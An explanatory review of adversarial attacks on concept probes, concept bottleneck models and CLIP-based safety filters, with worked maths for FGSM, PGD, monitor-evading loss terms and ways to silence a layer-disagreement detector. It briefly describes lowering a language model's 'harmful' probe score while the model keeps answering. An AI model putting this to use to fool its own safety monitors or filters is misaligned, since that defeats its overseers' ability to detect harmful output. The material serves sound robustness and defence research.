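# Adversarial attacks on concept probes and concept-based classifiers

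## What are concept probes, and what does it mean to attack one?

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a human-named concept, such as "striped" or "harmful", applies to an input, using the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to study what information a network carries at each stage of processing. Developers also run them alongside a model to detect unsafe content with little extra compute. An adversarial attack on a probe is an attempt to make its prediction wrong, usually by changing the input so slightly that a person would still describe it the same way. Concept-based classifiers, which use such predictions to make a decision, face the same kind of attack.

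### From pixels to a score

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. The activation at a layer, written h(x) for an input x, is the vector of numbers that the layer produces. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, receives a photograph of a zebra as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its last block of layers outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers. A probe can take this vector as its input instead of the pixels.

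Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe. They left the network exactly as it was, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of one layer at a time, and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. For a single concept the probe comes down to a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

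Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the score is above a threshold, often zero, for examples with the concept and below it for examples without.

Suppose the zebra's activation h(x) had only three entries, (2, 0.5, 1), and fitting had produced the weights w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1.5. The score is then 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the reading is "striped". The margin, or distance between the score and the threshold, is also 1.5. To change the reading to "not striped", an attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.5. Because w and b are fixed, the attacker can only do this by changing the photograph's pixels, which changes h(x).

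A linear probe can only work where a flat boundary separates the activations that carry the concept from those that don't. Alain and Bengio tested this in ResNet-50 with probes that predicted the object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, and a probe after the last block got 31% wrong. The error fell at nearly every step in between. Late layers are therefore a natural place to look for abstract concepts, although the best layer varies with the concept.

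A language model computes one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the probe has to turn many scores into one. The simplest baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, averages the weighted sums over all tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared averaging with using only the last token and with learning how much weight to give each token. They also tried two ways of computing w. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of examples, while the difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. They probed the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer).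 They found that the best way to combine the scores depended on the behaviour and the data, so two teams probing the same model for the same concept can easily end up with different probes.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe's high accuracy shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations, a correlational finding that is weaker than any causal claim about the model's computation. The network may carry information about stripes without using it, so an attack could change the probe's score while barely affecting the network's later computation or output.

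### Other ways to read a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned the linear probe into a tool for explaining classifiers. For example, an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and random photographs, then fits a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. It is in effect the w of a linear probe, scaled to length one. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

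The CAV then serves to test whether a concept influences an answer. Write z(h) for the network's "zebra" score as a function of the activation h, and v for the "striped" CAV. The sensitivity of one image is the rate at which z changes when the activation moves a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇z(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity barely above zero counts as much as a large one. Any handful of images, however meaningless, yields some CAV, so Kim and colleagues refitted the vector against fresh random examples, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed from 0.5 by a statistically significant amount. An attacker may have reason to falsify either a probe score, which describes one input,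 or a TCAV score, which describes a whole class.

In both methods the concept reading sits outside the network, and switching it off changes no answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts in the path of the computation instead. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, has a part g that predicts named concepts from the input and a part f that computes the answer from those concepts alone:

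answer = f(g(x))

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) describes a model that predicts ten clinical variables from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and uses them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. Another model in the paper identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Because the image can affect the answer only through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and get a corrected grade.

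How the developer trains the two parts matters for security. In sequential training, the developer first fits g to the concept labels alone, then trains f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum of concept errors and answer errors, so what the model treats as a "bone spur" can shift towards whatever helps predict the grade.

All of these methods start from a list of concepts that somebody wrote down. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

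h(x) ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

The d's are the dictionary directions and c is a constant. Each a is an SAE latent, and for any one input nearly all of the a's are zero. Researchers look through the inputs on which a latent is large and attach a label that seems to fit, such as "stripes". They then read the concept by checking whether its latent is active. Because the label is added after training and rests on somebody's judgement of examples, it may fit loosely even without an attack.

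The remaining family builds on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder produces a vector called a CLIP embedding. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A few words of text are enough to define a concept in this space, because their embedding can be compared with the embedding of an image.

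The safety checker of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, works this way. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the generator's public documentation, natolambert writes that the checker compares each finished image with a hard-coded list of "not safe for work" concepts, each with a hand-set weight. Bumblebee, another software library, has its own version of the filter, *safety checker*, which stores 17 "unsafe" and 3 "sensitive" concept vectors, computed in advance with CLIP's text model, and tests whether the image is far enough from each.

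Other developers put a small classifier, called a head, on top of the CLIP embedding. If the head is linear, it is a linear probe on CLIP. LAION, which publishes very large image–text datasets, built a head that returns a value between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports the LAION team's own figure of 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled samples. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested five conventional image safety classifiers, four of which used CLIP as their backbone.

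### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to change the concept reading and keep the answer. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, write this down as an optimisation problem for bottleneck models. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image that does the following:

maximise the difference between g(x) and g(x + δ), subject to the same predicted class for x and x + δ, and no pixel value changed by more than ε

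Keeping the predicted class unchanged hides the attack from a user who checks only the final grade. In a closely related attack on a language model's monitor, the attacker wants the model to keep answering a harmful request while the probe's "harmful" score drops below the threshold.

The more familiar aim in adversarial machine learning is to change the network's answer, so that it classifies the zebra as a sofa. If the concept readings still include "striped", the mismatch might expose the attack, but if they change along with the answer, the explanation supports the error. In a plain content filter, the concept reading is itself the decision, so the attacker can only choose between causing a missed concept and causing a false alarm.

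An attacker can also leave the input alone and corrupt the examples used to fit the probe. A CAV may be fitted to only a few dozen photographs, often collected from the open web. Altering or mislabeling some of them changes the vector, and therefore the probe's output for every later input.

An attack that modifies the input must leave its content unchanged. Painting stripes on a horse would also raise the probe's "striped" score, but the higher score would be correct.

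### What the attacker knows and may change

Researchers roughly classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the network's weights and the probe's w and b, and can compute how each pixel affects the score. A grey-box attacker knows only part of it. For example, they might have a copy of the public CLIP encoder but not the private head on top of it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, which may be numerical scores or just "allowed" and "blocked".

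Real systems don't always fit neatly on this scale. Stable Diffusion's developers hid the names of the forbidden concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to natolambert. But the filter needs the concept vectors to run, so anyone who runs it on their own computer has those vectors and can use them to compute an attack without knowing the names.

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the input. It is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that a person notice no difference. Two measures are common for images. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the ε in the problem above. The other is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

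The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 1/255 to each of the roughly 150,000 values in the zebra photograph gives a largest change of about 0.004, which nobody would see, and a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 makes a bright dot and gives 1 on both measures. A Euclidean budget of 1.2 would therefore allow the bright dot but exclude the invisible change, while a largest-change budget of 0.01 would do the reverse. A claim that a probe withstands attack means little without the measure and the size of the budget.

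For text, the budget is usually an edit distance, which is the number of tokens the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can be changed by 1/255. Even a small edit distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since deleting "not" can reverse a sentence. Experiments on text therefore need a separate check that the edits preserve the meaning.

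### Why a wrong reading matters

In medicine, concepts are meant to let a doctor check the reasoning behind a grade and act on it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker raises the value for bone spurs on a knee X-ray without changing the severity grade. The grade would give no sign of the attack, but the reported spur could lead to expensive medication or even surgery for a problem the patient does not have. Bottleneck models make this worse in one respect, because they are promoted as letting clinicians trust the intermediate values enough to use them to correct the model.

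In content moderation, the reading usually triggers an action without a person checking it first. Stable Diffusion's filter blocks generated images it classifies as sexual, so a reading that is too low lets a sexual image through and one that is too high blocks a harmless picture. An error can also affect more than one user. Qu and colleagues note that LAION uses image safety classifiers to flag unsafe pictures in its datasets LAION-400M and LAION-5B, the larger of which holds 5.85 billion image–text pairs. An unsafe image that the classifier misses stays unflagged for everyone who relies on those labels to clean their training data.

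## Why can an invisible change to an image flip a linear probe?

A linear probe's score depends slightly on nearly every pixel of a photograph. An attacker can shift each pixel imperceptibly in the direction that lowers the score, until the small effects add up to more than the margin and flip the probe's output.

### From the activation to the pixels

In activation space, the probe's boundary is the set of activations with a score of exactly zero. The shortest path across it runs along the weight vector w, so the distance from h(x) to the boundary is

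|s(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The toy zebra from the previous section had a score of 1.5 and weights (1.5, −1, 0.5), whose length is about 1.87. Its distance to the boundary is therefore about 0.80, and moving the activation from (2, 0.5, 1) to (1.36, 0.93, 0.79) brings the score to zero. The division by ‖w‖ matters because doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any reading. A large margin on its own doesn't show that a probe is hard to fool.

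The attacker controls only the pixels, so they need to know how much each one moves the score. Write gᵢ for the rate at which s changes when the pixel value xᵢ increases and all others stay fixed. The chain rule gives

gᵢ = w₁ · ∂h₁/∂xᵢ + w₂ · ∂h₂/∂xᵢ + …

The list of all the gᵢ is the gradient g. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers already use to train networks, computes all of it in one backward pass. For a small change δ to the image, the new score is approximately

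s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ can then be at most ε|gᵢ| in size, and it reaches that size when the pixel moves by the full ε. To lower the score, the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its gradient. The largest possible change is

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding rule for other budgets. With a Euclidean budget, for example, the best change points along the gradient g, and its effect is the budget times the Euclidean length of g.

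### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A "striped" probe gives a zebra photograph a margin of 4. The photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker may change each value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), and the average |gᵢ| is 0.001.

On average, changing one pixel value by the full budget moves the score by about 0.00003. Changing all of them, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. The score falls from 4 to −0.7, and the probe's reading flips to "not striped". A budget of 7/255 would also be enough. On a real photograph the shift is a little smaller, because a black pixel can't get any darker.

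Now suppose that every pixel value still changes by 8/255, but a coin flip decides each direction. Some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. If the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the total shift has a standard deviation of about 0.015, roughly 310 times smaller than the worst case. A developer who tested this probe with random noise would therefore conclude that it was extremely stable. The sum of n effects of similar size grows in proportion to n when they all have the same sign, but only in proportion to √n when their signs are random. Here √n is about 388, and the ratio is 310 rather than 388 because the average absolute value of a Gaussian gradient entry is only about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

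*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be on the order of √n times as large as the smallest successful attack to change the output. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers with gently curving decision boundaries, and found that the extended result gave accurate estimates for deep image networks of the time.

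A linear classifier that works directly on pixels involves no approximation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that increased the classifier's loss raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

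### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method. Against a probe that reads "striped", it is a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(g)

The step relies on the gradient staying the same from the original image to x′, which it usually doesn't in a deep network. Many hidden units output zero until their input passes a threshold and rise linearly after that, so the gradient changes whenever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their single-step attacked versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured. The linear estimate seems to explain most of an attack's effect,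 but it can be wrong about whether the probe flips when the margin is close to the limit of the budget.

Another invented probe shows how it can miss. Its score depends on the changes p and q to two pixel values, each limited to 0.1:

score = 0.13 − p − q + 3 · max(0, p − 0.06)

The last term is a hidden unit that stays off until p passes 0.06. At the start, raising either pixel lowers the score, so the single-step method sets both changes to 0.1. The linear estimate predicts a score of −0.07. But the hidden unit has switched on along the way, and the actual score is 0.05, so the reading doesn't flip. An attacker who takes steps of 0.025 and recomputes the gradient each time does better:

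| Step | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

After the third step, the hidden unit is on and raising p increases the score, so the fourth step moves p back down.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is this procedure with a rule that keeps the image inside the budget:

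1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α against the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and possibly restart from other random points and keep the best result.

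Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used 50 steps of size ε/4 with five restarts. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, used 20 steps with ε = 8/255. Their attack pulled the image's activation towards the average activation of a different set of images. Targeting the activation works without knowing the probe's weights, provided the attacker has the network or a good substitute.

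PGD also works on CLIP embeddings. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) had CLIP use cosine similarity to choose which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. One large CLIP model agreed with people in 81.7% of cases. After 100 iterations of a PGD variant that changed each pixel value in the reference picture by at most 4/255, it agreed in 0.0%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

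An attack may exist even if PGD fails to find one, because the search can get stuck. Ruling attacks out requires a mathematical certificate, which the section on defences covers. PGD also needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so attacks on text have to search over discrete tokens instead.

### Keeping the answer fixed and fooling several probes

An attacker who wants to change a concept reading often needs the model's final answer to stay the same. PGD can't follow the predicted class directly, because a class label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. The attacker can use the answer's lead r(x) instead, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, and minimise

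s(x + δ) + λ · max(0, κ − r(x + δ))

The second term is zero when the lead is at least κ and grows as the lead falls below κ. The constant λ sets the weight of the answer relative to the concept reading.

How much harder this extra condition makes the attack depends on the angle between g, the gradient of the concept score, and a, the gradient of the lead. If they are perpendicular, the attacker can lower the concept score without reducing the lead, at least for small changes. If they meet at 30 degrees and the attacker can't lose any of the lead, a Euclidean budget has to be twice as large as it would be without the condition. If they point the same way, every small change that lowers the concept score also lowers the lead. Even then, the attacker can lower the concept score somewhat if the classifier is confident, because a large lead can shrink without changing the answer.

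An attack on several probes at once has to push each probe's score past its threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single change usually can't align with all of a classifier's weight vectors. If the probes' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and the margins are equal, flipping k probes takes a Euclidean change √k times as long as flipping one, so flipping four takes a change twice as long. A smaller change is enough when the gradients are similar, but no small change can lower both scores when two gradients point in opposite directions.

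Holding other readings fixed can add much less to the size of an attack than flipping them. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker confined to a random subspace of m of the n dimensions needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, so even an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times as long. Holding 100 readings fixed in the zebra photograph removes 100 of 150,528 dimensions, which by this formula makes the change only about 0.03% longer. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, since the gradients of related concepts such as "striped" and "zebra" are unlikely to be random relative to each other. But it suggests that adding monitors makes the required change very little larger unless the attacker has to change the monitors' readings too.

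### Why do such directions exist?

The calculation assumes a gradient with many small entries whose combined effect exceeds the margin. It doesn't explain why trained networks have such gradients, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

One explanation is that the vulnerability comes from how developers set up and train networks. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the worst-case shift to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that developers start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, and that these weights are typically of size 1/√n. The shift then grows as n × 1/√n = √n, so an image with four times as many pixels makes the network twice as vulnerable. They proved this for nearly all standard architectures before training and found in experiments that it persisted afterwards. Penalising large gradients during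 training weakened the effect and eventually removed it. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

A newer experiment supports the link with image size but fits the √n rule only loosely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. They measured the mean squared pixel change that PGD needed for a 90% success rate. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about 6-fold from the smallest to the largest food photographs, and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to their generator. The √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall, since the largest pictures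 have 39 times as many pixels. For undefended networks on those two datasets, the fall ranged from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold. The trend also appeared for a small classifier on a frozen CLIP encoder, which resizes every picture to 224 × 224. The encoder's input stayed the same size, so the argument from starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

Some theorists attribute these attacks to high-dimensional geometry instead, and have proved that small attacks must exist for any classifier if the data are spread widely enough over the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy tiny regions of that space, and that these regions shrink as resolution rises. When they put their measurements into one of these theorems, its lower bound on the probability of an attack was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about those images.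 They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the architecture of neural networks.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the attacked directions correspond to real but fragile patterns in the data. A faint texture that people overlook may predict stripes in the training photographs, and a probe that relies on it can be both accurate and easy to fool. Their main evidence came from training a new network on deliberately mislabelled pictures. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After training on many such pictures, the new network classified many unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained information useful for recognising real cats.

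Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, interpret the same result differently. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers. If v is the "striped" direction, scaled to length one, a probe along it reads

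v · h = a + a₁(v · v₁) + a₂(v · v₂) + …

Here, a is how strongly "striped" itself is present, and the other terms are leakage from features whose directions overlap with v. In an ordinary photograph most features are absent, so the leakage is small, but an attacker can raise many of them together. For example, if 100 features each overlap with v by 0.05 and each rise by 0.2, they add 1.0 to the "striped" reading. On this account, the new network learned about cats from the altered dog pictures because the attack had activated a mixture of features that are useful in their own right. Gorton and Lewis offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

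They tested toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but could also mean that those activations were simpler in some other way. PGD raised the average number of active SAE latents in the last block from 126 to 351, while the single-step method barely changed it. This is consistent with an attack that raises many features at once, but the SAE might also fit poorly on activations unlike those it was trained on. Either way, someone who reads concepts from labelled latents would see many extra concepts in an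 attacked image.

Stevinson and colleagues built a small classification task in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all class directions perpendicular, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, at least in a task this simple.

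The results for their image classifiers were more mixed. They trained vision transformers on ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes well when that layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Both figures include only successful attacks, so attacks could still succeed with ten dimensions, even though overlap explained little about their side effects. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, strengthened the link between overlap and side effects even without a narrow layer, by making the network use fewer dimensions.

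Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is one cause among several. Their main results cover only the final layer, where researchers can read the class directions directly from the weights. Many concept probes use earlier layers, where researchers must find the features before they can measure any overlap.

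## When an attack changes a model's answer, do its concept readings change too?

Concept readings often change when an attack changes the model's answer, mainly in the network's later layers and for concepts that separate the old answer from the new one. Researchers have tested this by attacking only the final answer and measuring how the concept readings change. (The next section covers attacks on the readings themselves.) If an attack changes the readings in an unusual way, a developer could use that change to detect it, but an attacker who knows this can try to avoid detection.

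### Zebras with the wrong concept scores

Kim and colleagues ran a small test in an appendix to their 2017 paper on TCAV. They used a single step of the fast gradient sign method to make a network classify two kinds of picture as zebras: images of essentially random noise, and imperceptibly altered photographs of other things. The attack worked almost perfectly on both.

Kim and colleagues then compared TCAV scores. Real zebra photographs have a high "striped" score. The attacked images had a different distribution of scores, even though the network classified them as zebras too. They suggested recording the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when suspicious images departed from them, but cautioned that this might not be enough for a defence.

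A TCAV score describes a set of images, so the alert would need a group of suspicious images. The score also measures how the zebra output would respond to more stripes, not whether the network detects stripes in an image. The comparison was with real zebras rather than with the same images before the attack, so it shows a mismatch but not what the attack changed.

### From lemon to tomato

In June 2024, a small team published a preliminary experiment that tracked concept probes during an attack. They used CLIP's vision encoder and photographs of 36 classes of fruit and vegetables, with about 2,600 photographs for training. Two annotators labelled the colours, shapes and backgrounds. The team trained a classifier on top of the encoder and a separate logistic regression probe for each concept at each layer. They then altered the images in repeated fast-gradient steps towards a wrong answer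 and read the probes along the way.

An attack changed the model's answer from "lemon" to "tomato" in only a few steps. At layer 11, the last one probed, the "ovaloid" reading faded and the "sphere" reading appeared, but the "sphere" reading didn't change at layers 0 and 6. When an attack changed the answer from "lemon" to "banana", the "yellow" reading stayed the same at all three layers.

The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues suggest why yellow might stay. In those networks, the best attack changes each input feature in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the target class's direction and the original class's direction. If an attack on a real network moves the activation roughly along that difference, the reading of a probe with direction v changes in proportion to

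v · w(target) − v · w(original)

Suppose "yellow" overlaps by 0.4 with both "lemon" and "banana". The difference is zero, so the "yellow" reading doesn't change when an attack changes the answer from one to the other. If "sphere" overlaps by 0.1 with "lemon" and by 0.5 with "tomato", its reading rises when an attack changes "lemon" to "tomato". These overlaps are invented and CLIP's encoder isn't linear, so the rule is only a possible explanation of the fruit results.

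The team called their analysis qualitative, showing individual images and giving no detection rate. They weren't confident that their probes measured the named concepts, and they warned that the late appearance of "sphere" might come from how they had labelled the data. The flat readings in early layers may also reflect weak probes. The "sphere" probes worked better in later layers, and a probe that can barely recognise a sphere at layer 0 may stay flat whatever the attack does. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in other networks, where probes for colours were accurate in all layers but probes for objects and people improved with depth.

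### How the change grows through the network

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) compared activations directly, so its evidence doesn't depend on the quality of any probe. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes and used three gradient-based attacks to push each photograph towards each of the other seven classes, producing 42,000 attacked images across five convolutional networks. They then computed the cosine similarity between the original and attacked activations at several depths. The similarity fell faster and faster with depth, and was close to 0.2 under PGD in the last layers they tested in ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

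The late layers aren't always the most affected, though. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) counted the neurons that were important only for attacked images. It found few in layers 0 to 2, up to 30–40% in layers 3 to 8, and markedly fewer in the last one or two layers. The fruit experiment used a different measure, comparing whole activations. Still, a developer can't assume that its pattern, with no change at layer 6 and a clear change at layer 11, will hold in another network.

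Mikriukov and colleagues also looked for concepts without naming them in advance. They broke the activations into a few recurring components and examined the image regions where each was strong. When they attacked images of fire trucks to make ResNet-18 answer "taxi", a component for windshields shifted to different parts of the picture. Under one attack, the component for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance, and a new component appeared that the researchers couldn't interpret.

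The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, replaced the fewest components. In the fire truck example, it mostly changed how much each component mattered, and every original component still had a counterpart afterward. A monitor that only checks which concepts are present could miss such an attack.

Next, they decomposed the change itself, which is the attacked activation minus the original one:

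h(x + δ) − h(x)

Depending on the network and the attack, between 0.3% and 11.5% of the possible components accounted for half of the variance in this change. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up most of the change, but this fits some networks better than others. In ResNet-18, 58% of the components were needed to account for 90% of the variance under PGD.

They then extracted three directions from the changes and moved the original activation along one direction at a time. Typically two of the three raised the target class and lowered the original one, though more slowly than the full change did. The directions were similar across attack methods. In ResNet-50, attacks targeting "taxi" shared directions whether they started from a vehicle, an animal or a fruit.

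This suggests that an attack mostly adds evidence for the target, and that concepts linked to the target are the most useful to monitor. But the method may exaggerate this pattern. To extract the directions, the researchers set every negative entry in the change to zero, which discards most of the information about what the attack removed from the original class. They also tested only convolutional networks and attacks with a chosen target.

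### An alarm based on disagreeing layers

The fruit team proposed using the difference between early and late layers to detect attacks. One suspicious pattern is a concept that is absent at layer 0 and present at layer 11. Another is a concept that rises and then vanishes: in one attacked image, the "sphere" reading was 0.35 at layer 4, 0.8 at layer 8 and 0 at layer 10. For a single concept, the simplest version of the alarm computes

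D(x) = |late reading − early reading|

and flags the image if D(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

An early layer must already represent the concept, or the probes will disagree on ordinary pictures too. The concept must also differ between the true class and the attacker's target. Early layers represent colours, but "yellow" doesn't help detect an attack that changes the model's answer from lemon to banana. Shapes would help there, but early layers may not represent them. Since the developer doesn't know the target in advance, they need labelled examples of many concepts to build the alarm.

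The probes must also measure the concepts they are named after, and high accuracy doesn't establish that they do. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a simple way to train probes without any examples of the target concept. Across 148 concepts, these probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for standard probes. If a "sphere" probe responds to something that often appears with spheres instead of to the spheres themselves, its reading could differ from that of the sphere probe in another layer for reasons unrelated to an attack.

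The random choice of training examples also adds noise. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a concept vector for "tail" to retrieve pictures of cats. The vector retrieved between 18% and 86% of the cats, depending on which random examples they contrasted with the tails. They cut the standard deviation from about 21 to 6 percentage points by first altering the training examples to push the two groups further apart.

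Soni and colleagues also tested concept vectors under attack, at one layer of the network. They altered images until the network misclassified them, then computed each image's "distance" from the concept vector, defined as the inverse of its sensitivity to the concept. The attacked images stayed closer to the new vectors than to the standard ones, which the researchers interpret as robustness. But sensitivity describes how the output would respond to the concept, so the result doesn't show that a probe would still read the concept correctly. A measure that changes less under attack may also be less useful for detecting attacks, since a detector relies on that change.

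Even good probes need a threshold that ordinary images rarely exceed. Suppose an attacker has altered 1,000 of a million uploaded images, and the alarm catches all of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It would raise about 51,000 alerts, and only about 2% of them would be real attacks. The threshold and probes are also specific to one network because, as *GraphRectify* (2026) points out, a detector that relies on internal activations is tied to the model that produces them.

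### When the attacker knows about the alarm

So far, the attacker has ignored the probes. An attacker who has them can include them in the loss and minimise

L(x + δ) + λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ)

The first term is small when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The second works like the earlier penalty for losing the answer's lead, but applies when the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

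The attacker can avoid the alarm without restoring the original readings. Suppose an attacked lemon has an early "sphere" reading of 0.2 and a late one of 0.9, and τ is 0.5. The disagreement is 0.7, so the alarm goes off. Lowering the late reading to 0.69 or raising the early one to 0.41 would reduce the disagreement to 0.49, which is enough to keep the alarm from going off.

As with the earlier attack that kept the answer fixed, the difficulty depends on how closely the concept reading and the answer are linked. If the "sphere" probe only detects something that usually accompanies tomatoes, silencing the alarm may add almost no difficulty. The fruit study didn't include this attack, and there seems to be no published test of it on concept probes at different layers.

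The closest experiment is in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025). Its detector also looks for inconsistency between layers, but it doesn't use named concepts. Small networks, trained only on ordinary images, reconstruct each intermediate layer's activation from the last layer's. A large error concentrated in a few layers raises the detector's score. The score also measures how much the model's answer changes when the image is mildly transformed.

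The detector was nearly perfect against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it had an AUC of 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

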